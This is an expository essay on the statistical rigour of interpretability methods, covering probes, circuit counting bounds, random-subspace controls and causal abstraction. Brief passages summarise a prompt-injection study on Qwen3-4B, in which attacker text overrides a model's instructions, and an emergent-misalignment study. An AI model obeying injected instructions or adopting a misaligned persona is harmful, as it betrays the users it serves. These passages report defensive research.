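Estimates of the coefficient are rough because they come from random sampling of nearby weights and assume that the network sits at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust which of two estimates is larger more than they trust the values themselves. They used the coefficient to study how heads develop, but comparing its value on an evaluation set with its value on the training data would also give a rough idea of how much of a component the evaluation set exercises.

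### Low rank can be real

A network may use only a few directions for a task, even though the counting argument shows that ten inputs can't establish this. The argument also assumes that the explainer can adjust every entry of a matrix. The three-step account of the name task has no weights to adjust, and it correctly predicted that GPT-2 would do worse when both names occur twice.

The natural check is to use varied inputs, and many more of them than the supposed number of directions. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) arranged logits in large matrices covering many combinations of prompts and responses, and found low approximate rank in a wide range of language models. Their result concerns outputs rather than internal activations, but it shows that low rank can occur on varied text.

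Another check is to add inputs and see whether the rank rises, as it should if a shortage of inputs is keeping it low. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, a study of how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt. The tasks were 34 factual relations, such as naming a country's capital. The researchers identified the directions that best linked the model's activations to the correct answers and kept enough of them to account for 98% of that link.

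The number of directions fell from 69 to 61 with more examples, then stayed at 61 or 62 between 150 and 210 examples. This is good evidence that the sample size was not determining the rank. But the added examples came from the same family of relations, so the rank might still reflect how uniform the tasks were. Adding new kinds of relation would test this better.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these directions. Accuracy was 66.0% with correct examples in the prompt and 40.0% with shuffled ones. They copied 73 of the 4,096 activation dimensions from the runs with correct examples into the runs with shuffled ones. This raised accuracy to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions closed none of the gap.

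### Random subspaces as a control

A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. Researchers can test whether the directions in a subspace are special by repeating the experiment with a random subspace of the same rank. If the random subspace works equally well, the first result does not show that the original directions are special.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a study of prompt injection, where an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. In cases where Qwen3-4B obeyed the attacker, they replaced its activation at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. The model then resisted in 90.5% of cases. When they kept only the part of the change along the top eight principal components, out of 2,560 dimensions, it resisted in 81.0%. One component gave 33.3% and sixteen gave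 89.3%. Eight is far fewer than the number of prompts, so the rank alone doesn't guarantee this result.

The random control comes from a second version of the experiment, so its figures aren't comparable with the 81.0%. In that version, the change is the difference between two averages, which is a single vector. One well-chosen direction could therefore capture all of it, so the success of eight directions doesn't measure the size of the mechanism. The control can still show whether the choice of directions matters.

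Tang and colleagues ran a similar control, trying to make the model answer according to a different relation. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) copies eight dimensions of activation from a language model into the version trained with reinforcement learning, and measures how much of the gap between the two closes. Each row of the table measures something different, so the percentages can only be compared within a row.

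| Experiment | Learned subspace | Random subspace | Another control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model resist an attack | 85.7% | 38.1% | – |
| Switching the model to another relation | 58.8% | 2.3% | 3.3%, with a subspace learned from an unrelated task |
| Closing the gap after reinforcement learning | 75% | −3% | 22%, with the top eight principal components |

In all three experiments the learned directions do much better than random ones, but a random subspace is often a weak baseline. On average, a random $k$-dimensional subspace contains $k/d$ of the squared length of a $d$-dimensional activation, because all directions are equally likely. Eight random dimensions out of 5,120 contain about 0.16% of it. Removing or replacing so little would hardly affect most networks, whatever the learned subspace does.

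Low activation rank weakens one of the comparisons in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). In the study, a model fine-tuned on bad advice in a narrow area also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Removing a small subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut these answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of equal rank made no difference. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, so removing the random subspace took out very little. The fall to 0.0% is still a large effect, but the control doesn't show whether those directions are special or whether removing any heavily used directions would have done the same.

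Wen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by matching the random subspace for energy, a measure of the size of the change, which may be one reason it reached 38.1%. The principal components in the reinforcement learning study are similarly a tougher control, because the activations vary most along them. They closed 22% of the gap, while random directions closed none. The subspace from an unrelated task is also a good control. It comes from the same procedure as the learned one, so it shows that the procedure alone doesn't make a subspace effective.

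A random control can also overturn a claim. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe could read a distance from the activations of small models trained on matching brackets. Removing the two, four or eight dimensions that the probe relied on had almost no effect on the models' accuracy, while removing the same number of random dimensions lowered it substantially. The models therefore weren't using the distance in the form the probe had found.

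A learned subspace is chosen because it changes the output, so it will usually beat a random one whether or not the model normally uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that replacing the contents of a subspace can change a model's output in the expected way even when the model keeps the relevant information elsewhere, because the replacement can activate a normally dormant pathway. The paper reports such cases in both the name task and the recall of facts.

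All these controls also use the same prompts as the result they are checking. Wen and colleagues split their examples in half, learned a subspace from each half, and found that the two had similar effects. This makes an accident of sampling unlikely, but both halves came from the same artificial setting, in which the model plays a customer service agent. On two public collections of more varied attacks, replacing the entire activation made the model resist only about 12% of the time, though the effect still peaked in the late layers. On two other collections with more uniform wording, the figure was 66% to 70%. Testing random subspaces on the original prompts could not have revealed the drop on varied attacks.

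## How many test inputs does it take to rule out a lucky fit?

The number of test inputs needed depends on how many explanations the researcher chose from. A single explanation written down before the test has only one chance to match the network by luck, but a search through billions of candidates will probably turn up a wrong one that passes a short test.

### How much a linear probe can fit

A linear probe multiplies each of an activation's $d$ numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest two-class probe, for example one that separates positive from negative sentiment, labels an activation positive when the total is above zero. This rule divides the space of activations with a flat boundary through the origin.

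There are $2^p$ ways to attach two labels to $p$ activations. Cover (1965) showed in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* how many of these labelings such a boundary can reproduce. The count assumes that the activations are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number, $C(p, d)$, by adding one activation at a time. Any labelling that the probe can fit on the first $p$ activations extends to at least one labelling of $p + 1$. It extends to two if some boundary that fits the old labels also passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p, d-1)$ labellings of this kind. Therefore

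$$C(p+1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d-1)$$

and repeating the step gives

$$C(p, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{p-1}{i}$$

In two dimensions, a line through the origin can produce 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. In $d$ dimensions, the probe can fit every labelling of up to $d$ points and exactly half the labellings of $2d$ points.

GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of 768 prompts in general position, including one chosen by coin flips. A perfect score on the 768 prompts that trained the probe is therefore vacuous. The probe can still fit more than 99.9% of the labellings of 1,400 prompts and half the labellings of 1,536, but only about one in 30,000 of the labellings of 1,700.

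Fitting the old labels also doesn't determine the probe's output on a new prompt. By Orhan's argument, $C(p, d-1)$ of the $C(p, d)$ labellings the probe can fit leave the new label open, because probes that fit the old data can disagree on it. With 1,536 prompts and 768 dimensions, that is 96% of those labellings. With 2,304 prompts it is still about half.

Low activation rank, which leaves many of an explanation's weights free, reduces the number of labellings a probe can fit. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that if $p$ activations span only $r$ dimensions, and any $r$ of them are independent, a probe can fit $C(p, r)$ labellings. For a hundred such activations in ten dimensions, that is only about three in $10^{18}$ of the possible labellings, so luck would be a poor explanation for a perfect score. The probe could still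 be reading something that correlates with the label in those prompts, such as which name comes first. And if the hundred prompts produce only ten different activations, they count as ten points, and a probe can fit any labelling of those points when they are independent.

### Choosing from a finite list

Circuits are easier to count than probes, because a network has a finite number of components to include or leave out. Suppose a wrong explanation disagrees with the network on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The probability that it makes no errors on $n$ independent test inputs is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If the researcher could have chosen any of $M$ explanations, the probability that at least one bad one passes is at most $M e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

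$$n \geq \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

*Occam's Razor and PAC Learning* (2014) gives this bound for any procedure that picks a rule consistent with all its data. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of being misled and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error rate.

There are about $10^{87.6}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so specifying one takes about 291 bits, and $\ln M$ is about 202. To be 95% confident that the error is at most 5%, the researcher needs (202 + 3) / 0.05, or roughly 4,100 independent inputs. The table applies the same targets to other choices.

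| What the researcher chose from | $\ln M$ | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation, written down before the test | 0 | 60 |
| 1,000 versions of an explanation | 6.9 | 200 |
| Any 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads | 65.6 | 1,400 |
| Any 30 of 10,000 nodes | 201.6 | 4,100 |
| Any 768 probe weights, at 16 bits each | 8,517 | 170,000 |

Testing a circuit takes far fewer prompts if a researcher chooses it on one set and then tests it on a fresh set, as in the first row. Only one circuit reaches that test, however many the search considered, so 60 prompts are enough. This holds only if the fresh prompts play no part in the choice. If the researcher tries 1,000 versions and reports the one that does best on the held-out set, the second row applies.

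The larger numbers are also conservative. The calculation adds up the risk from every candidate as if each were a separate chance to be fooled, but two circuits that share 29 of their 30 nodes will often make the same mistakes. Testing as many inputs as the bound requires is enough for the guarantee, but fewer may also be enough.

On the other hand, the bound applies only to explanations that make no errors on the test, which circuits rarely manage. If we allow errors and ask only that the true error rate be within five percentage points of the measured one, the standard bound is

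$$n \geq \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For the 30-node circuit, that comes to about 41,000 inputs, ten times as many as before.

### Ten names, 4,100 prompts

A template that varies only a name, with ten possible names, can produce only ten distinct prompts. A researcher could draw 4,100 prompts from it and satisfy the formula, but the guarantee would cover only those ten, which the researcher could have checked one by one.

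We could instead treat the ten names as a random sample of all names and use them to bound an explanation's error rate on the rest. If we wrote down a single explanation in advance, a perfect score on ten cases limits its error rate to about 30%. If we used those same cases to choose a circuit from the 10,000 nodes, the formula gives a limit of about 2,046%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

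To test the name circuit, Wang and colleagues could generate far more than the 1,400 prompts in the table, but all of them would share the same 15 templates. If the claim is about sentences of this kind in general, 15 is closer to the real sample size than 1,400. Even that assumes they drew the templates at random from the sentences of interest, but they wrote the templates themselves.

The bound applies only to new draws from the distribution that supplied the test inputs. The rule "$x_1$" for the AND network would pass a million independent tests with $x_2$ fixed at 1, because its error rate on that distribution is zero.

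Narrowing the test doesn't help single out the right explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a set of predicted answers to queries about a network, where a query can be an ordinary input or an intervention on a component. If at least one explanation answers every query correctly, removing queries either leaves the set of explanations that pass the test unchanged or makes it larger.

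### Explanations fitted around single inputs

Some methods explain one input at a time by fitting a simple function, usually linear, to the network's behaviour in a neighbourhood of that input. The researcher chooses the size of the neighbourhood. Almost any smooth network looks linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so a good fit is easy to get. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, worked out what happens to the guarantee as neighbourhoods shrink.

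Let $f$ be the network, $g_x$ the simple function fitted around an input $x$, and $N_x$ a distribution over points near $x$. The usual score is neighbourhood fidelity:

$$\text{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[(f(x') - g_x(x'))^2\right]$$

To compute this metric, we alter a real input slightly and measure how badly the explanation for the original input predicts the network's output on the altered one. Despite its name, the metric is an error, so lower is better.

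Altered inputs can be unlike anything the network normally receives. Li and colleagues give the example of a network $f(x) = x_1 - \beta x_1 x_2^2$ and data in which $x_2$ is always 0. On real data, the network outputs $x_1$. But if we add random noise of variance 1 to both coordinates, the best linear explanation at the origin gives $x_1$ a weight of $1 - \beta$. With $\beta = 10$ the weight is −9, so the explanation predicts that the output falls as $x_1$ rises, even though it rises on all real data.

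They propose mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, which swaps the two roles:

$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\right]$$

Here the real input $x$ is the one to predict, and the explanations come from points around it. In the example, the mirrored version recovers the correct weight of 1 from two data points.

Li and colleagues point out that the mirrored score can fail to show that a network ignores a feature. If a third feature, $x_3$, always equals $x_1$ in the data, then the explanations $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1 + 2x_3$ all score perfectly, even though the network ignores $x_3$. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity would detect that $x_3$ has no effect, because random noise breaks the correlation. The mirrored score is better for predicting the network on realistic inputs, but finding out what the network depends on requires inputs that the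 data don't contain.

### The disjointedness factor

Suppose a method fits all its explanations to the same $m$ real inputs and gives nearby inputs more weight. The explanations might fit those inputs well and do badly on new ones. Li and colleagues show that, with high probability,

$$\text{MNF on new inputs} \leq \text{MNF on the fitted inputs} + O\left(\rho_S\, R \ln m\right)$$

$R$ measures how flexible the simple functions are, and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The disjointedness factor, $\rho_S$, measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. If $p_i$ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around the $i$-th input, then

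$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x')^2}\; dx'$$

The factor is 1 when all the neighbourhoods are identical. There is then effectively one explanation for everything, and the extra term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, apart from the logarithm. If no two neighbourhoods overlap, the factor is $\sqrt{m}$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt{m}$, so more data no longer improves the guarantee.

In a simplified case where every neighbourhood covers the same fraction of the data, the factor is one divided by the square root of that fraction. With 10,000 inputs and neighbourhoods that each cover 1% of them, the factor is 10. Each explanation is then fitted to 100 inputs, and the extra term is about as large as it would be for a single function fitted to that many. If each neighbourhood covers only its own input, the factor is 100, and any function with the right value at that one point fits perfectly.

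Li and colleagues tested the prediction on neural networks trained on several small regression datasets. They fitted linear explanations to half of the held-out data and scored them on the other half. As neighbourhoods grew, the error on the fitted half rose steadily, because a linear function fits a larger region less well, but the error on the other half fell over part of the range. A researcher who looked only at the fitted half would have chosen the smallest neighbourhoods, even where larger ones predicted new inputs better. At some intermediate widths, the factor grew only as about $m^{0.2}$ without a sharp rise in error, so for these datasets the bound tightens with more data.

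Li and colleagues warn that for images and other data with many dimensions, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial. Language-model activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they probably have the same problem. The theorem also concerns the average over all explanations, which can be good even if the explanation of the decision someone wants to understand is bad.

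The theorem is less relevant to methods that generate new altered inputs around every example, because their users can make the sampling error as small as they want by querying the network more. But more samples can't correct a badly chosen neighbourhood.

### Control tasks for probes

Bounds tend to be loose, and for many methods nobody knows how to count the choices. A null comparison avoids the counting by measuring how well the method does when there is nothing to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019) presented an early version for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

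The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which replaces its real tag in every sentence. Since the random tags have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
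|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest one does nearly as well on nonsense tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe can score nearly that high by memorising a list of words. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones.

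This kind of memorisation depends on the inputs. The highest possible score on the control task is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. If a test set uses the same few words as the training set, the probe only has to memorise a short list of words. Hewitt and Liang found that training part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences made them more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list.

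Selectivity can also change the conclusion about a network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess tags without any representation of grammar.

A control task is reliable only if the representation can't help predict the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to get labels from a language model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown it to be the most selective. The paper questions whether random labels isolate what the probe contributes.

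Researchers now design controls around the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the paper trains control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. Each probe is scored by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't account for the difference.

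### Random networks as a baseline

A control task keeps the network and scrambles the labels. The test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposed in December 2025 can also keep the labels and scramble the network. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the original. If $k$ of them do, the p-value is

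$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

The p-value is the probability of a score at least this good if the original were another random copy. If three of 100 copies match the original's score, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches that score.

The test is useful even for probes scored on held-out data. In the film-review experiment on BERT, each probe was trained on 900 sentences. Each BERT activation vector has 768 numbers, so by Cover's count a linear probe could have fitted almost any labelling of those sentences. Scoring the probes on the other 100 sentences removes that problem, yet the probes on random networks were still not significantly worse than those on BERT. A random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can probably learn which words are common in favourable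 reviews.

A third experiment tested whether the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, contain a map of the world. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. Before the first layer, the probes already explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random copies kept the model's trained word vectors and scrambled only the layers above them, and by the last layer of these copies the share explained had fallen to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly but reliably better. If the probes had been compared only with guessing, the layers would have seemed responsible for the whole map, when most of it was already in the word vectors.

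The result therefore depends on what the researcher randomises. The paper lists other options, including resetting a single block of layers, using a partly trained version of the network, and rotating the activations at random. Rotation takes little compute and would suit a claim about individual neurons. It would be useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match would give exactly the same score.

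The same comparison with random networks applies to circuits, since a search can find a circuit that scores well even on a nonsense task. If random networks also score 100% on ten prompts, the test shows that those prompts are too easy to fit. But the paper calls beating a random network "a very low bar", and a wrong explanation can do it. On receiver-first prompts, the false rule "output the first name" matches GPT-2 but would hardly ever match a network with random weights, which hasn't been trained to output names. The rule would therefore pass with the smallest possible p-value.

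## Can incompatible explanations all pass the same test?

A network with two binary inputs has four possible input combinations, so a researcher can test an explanation on all of them. Even then, rival explanations can all score 100%. The network below computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. It has four hidden neurons and outputs 1 when their weighted sum is above zero.

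| $x_1, x_2$ | $h_1$: only $x_1$ is on | $h_2$: only $x_2$ is on | $h_3$: at least one is on | $h_4$: both are on | $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a circuit can be any subset of the four neurons, with the others set to zero. Of the 16 subsets, six give the right output on every input. The two smallest, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$, share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. One detects an input that is on by itself, while the other tests that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Further testing can't decide between them because every possible input has already been tested.

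A single circuit can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the circuit $\{h_3, h_4\}$, $h_3$ is 1 when at least one input is on, and $h_4$ is 1 only when both are, so the output neuron never receives $h_4 = 1$ together with $h_3 = 0$. The rules "$h_3$ and not $h_4$" and "$h_3$ XOR $h_4$" differ only in that case, so both match the output neuron on all four inputs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes this problem, called non-identifiability, as the impossibility of inferring a unique explanation from observed data. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied it in networks trained on logic gates such as XOR, which were small enough to check every candidate explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of their results, that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm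 can match different parts of it.

Redundancy makes the number of working circuits grow quickly. If the network above had five copies of $h_1$ and five of $h_2$, any circuit made only of these copies, with at least one of each, would work. That alone gives 31 × 31 = 961 circuits.

### Testing an algorithm from the inside

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings of $\{h_3, h_4\}$. We run the network on (0, 0), but copy in the value of $h_4$ from a run on (1, 1). This makes $h_4$ 1 and $h_3$ 0, a combination that no input produces. The XOR reading predicts an output of 1, while "$h_3$ and not $h_4$" predicts 0. The weighted sum is −2, so the network outputs 0 and the XOR reading is wrong.

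Causal abstraction makes this kind of test a general standard. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every change to the algorithm's variables has a counterpart inside the network that leads to the same result, so matching the network's outputs on ordinary inputs is not enough.

A common test case is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

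Suppose the main input, called the base, is "circle, circle; star, moon". The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. Take a second input, the source, whose first pair doesn't match. If some part of the network records whether the first pair matches, copying that part from the source into the base should change the answer to yes, because now neither pair matches. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such predictions that come true:

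$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{b,\,s}\big[\, N(b;\, z \leftarrow z_s) = A(b;\, v \leftarrow v_s) \,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, $N$ is the network's answer with the activation $z$ copied from the source, and $A$ is the algorithm's answer with the variable $v$ copied from the source.

Finding $z$ is difficult because a trained network seldom stores a variable in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore first re-express the activation in new coordinates, using an invertible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back into an ordinary activation. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, uses gradient descent to find a map for which the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions. It usually considers only rotations, which are linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction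 Underpins Computational Explanation* that a search over plain sets of neurons failed to find the pair-matching algorithm in a trained network, but a search over rotations found it.

### Any algorithm in any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some restriction on the map, the standard is empty. Any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, in the sense researchers normally test, under five assumptions:

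1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its answers already agree with the algorithm's.

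Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

In the proof, the map does the computation that the algorithm is supposed to do. Since every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activation and calculate all the algorithm's variables. It puts each variable in one coordinate and stores the information it needs about the input in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates may hold a combination of values that no input produces. The map then converts that combination into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such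 an activation exists.

The theorem concerns only swaps whose values come from real inputs, directly or through earlier swaps. Researchers use the same restriction in practice because they can't test every conceivable activation. This restriction also makes it possible to build a perfect map piece by piece. If the inputs can be listed, so can the states that the swaps can reach, and the map can treat each state as a separate row of a lookup table. Such a map would pass even if researchers tested it on every possible input.

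### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. They first tested a small three-layer network that solved the pair-matching task almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stored the separate results there. But accuracy was close to perfect in every layer when they used non-linear maps.

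The most complex maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights. A third algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, since the information seemed to be present in the network.

For the name task, their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% on models of every size when the weights were still random.

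In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network can already solve the task. Since an untrained model scores 100%, the same score on a trained model is vacuous.

Linear maps were more informative. On the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but they have no formal argument for it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that these maps can learn some of the task themselves.

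These scores came from held-out examples, but the names in them also appeared in the examples used to train the maps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low, so the maps had evidently learned something about particular names. A perfect map for all names may still exist, but testing on new names showed that the search had not found one.

### Can a rock run a program?

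Philosophers had already argued about whether implementation is this easy. In 1988, Hilary Putnam claimed that any ordinary object implements any finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's exact physical state is always changing slightly, so we can label its states at four successive moments A, B, A and B, and under that labelling the rock has run the automaton.

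David Chalmers replied that Putnam's labelling describes only what happened. He argued that a real implementation must also go into the right states for inputs that didn't occur, and that its parts must affect one another as the automaton's parts do. In neural network terms, Putnam's labelling has perfect fidelity on an evaluation distribution containing a single run. Checking Chalmers's conditions would require a wider distribution and interventions.

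Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is an even stronger version of Putnam's argument. Its maps give the right answer for every input and every swap, so they seem to meet the requirements that philosophers introduced to avoid counting rocks as computers. Testing on more inputs is therefore enough to rule out a labelling made after the fact, but not an alignment map with unlimited freedom.

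Geiger and colleagues still accept unrestricted maps as a definition of implementation, because such a map provides complete control, at least in principle. It specifies how to change the network so that it behaves as if one of the algorithm's variables had changed. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

One circuit for the pair-matching task checks whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of it records whether the second pair matches, but this can be recovered from the circuit's two results, which agree exactly when the second pair matches. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that checks the pairs separately. Because no single value in the circuit holds the result for the second pair, changing that result means rewriting one of the circuit's functions.

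Geiger and colleagues think a map that passes the test would be enough if researchers only wanted to control one system on one fixed set of inputs. Usually they also want to predict what the system will do on new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child checks each pair separately, they should also be able to do the task with pairs of arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect that, because it depends on a translation that the child's own reasoning may not use. Explaining a system therefore requires limiting which maps are allowed, even if showing that it implements an algorithm does not.

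Geiger and colleagues don't say exactly what the restriction should be, but they expect it to depend on the system and the task. Linear maps are a plausible choice, partly because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable non-linearly, though smaller networks do contain such variables. This leaves open the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues describe: a linear map may miss what a network does, but a sufficiently flexible map can find computations that the network doesn't perform. Performance on new kinds of input is probably the best available guide, because it doesn't require choosing the restriction in advance.

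### When a swap wakes up an unused pathway

Even linear maps can get a perfect score for the wrong reason. For example, a network could receive a number $x$, compute the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third contributes to the output.

If we run the network on 1 and replace the part of its activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on 5, the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. That is what we would expect if this direction carried the value of $x$, and the swap works equally well for any other pair of numbers. It works because the direction combines the first neuron, which varies with $x$ but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but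 normally stays at 0. The swap therefore uses the difference in the first neuron's value between the two runs to change the second.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion and reports an example in GPT-2 small. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that the model uses to represent each name's position in the first clause. The table shows the effect of copying various parts of the activation from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. If the logit difference fell by more than 100%, the other name had the higher logit on average.

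| Part copied from the other prompt | Fall in logit difference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the running sum after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying one direction in the MLP had a sizeable effect, but copying the whole activation, which includes that direction, did not. The model produces the whole activation in normal use, so copying it leaves the unused pathway inactive. Copying the direction alone creates a mixture that the model wouldn't normally produce. The direction in the running sum had a much larger effect, and other experiments suggested that the model does use it. According to the paper, the illusion seems to be strongest when the search overfits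 a small dataset.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the paper they are answering. They argue that these directions reveal real facts about how a network can behave, and that the experimental evidence for harmful illusions is weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their earlier study of a larger model, Alpaca, had reached about 85%, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. This is a good objection to the GPT-2 example, since anyone using interchange-intervention accuracy would have rejected that direction, but it doesn't apply to the toy network, where the misleading direction scores 100%.

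Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that has no effect on later computation and checks whether the rest still works. They apply it to the third neuron in the toy network, which both sides accept as the right answer. The output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the neuron. However, they got 1.8 by using a shortened vector. They expect an even larger fall when the vector has its usual length of 1, but the output is then 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5, so they are still right that the test can't be used to identify illusions in this network.

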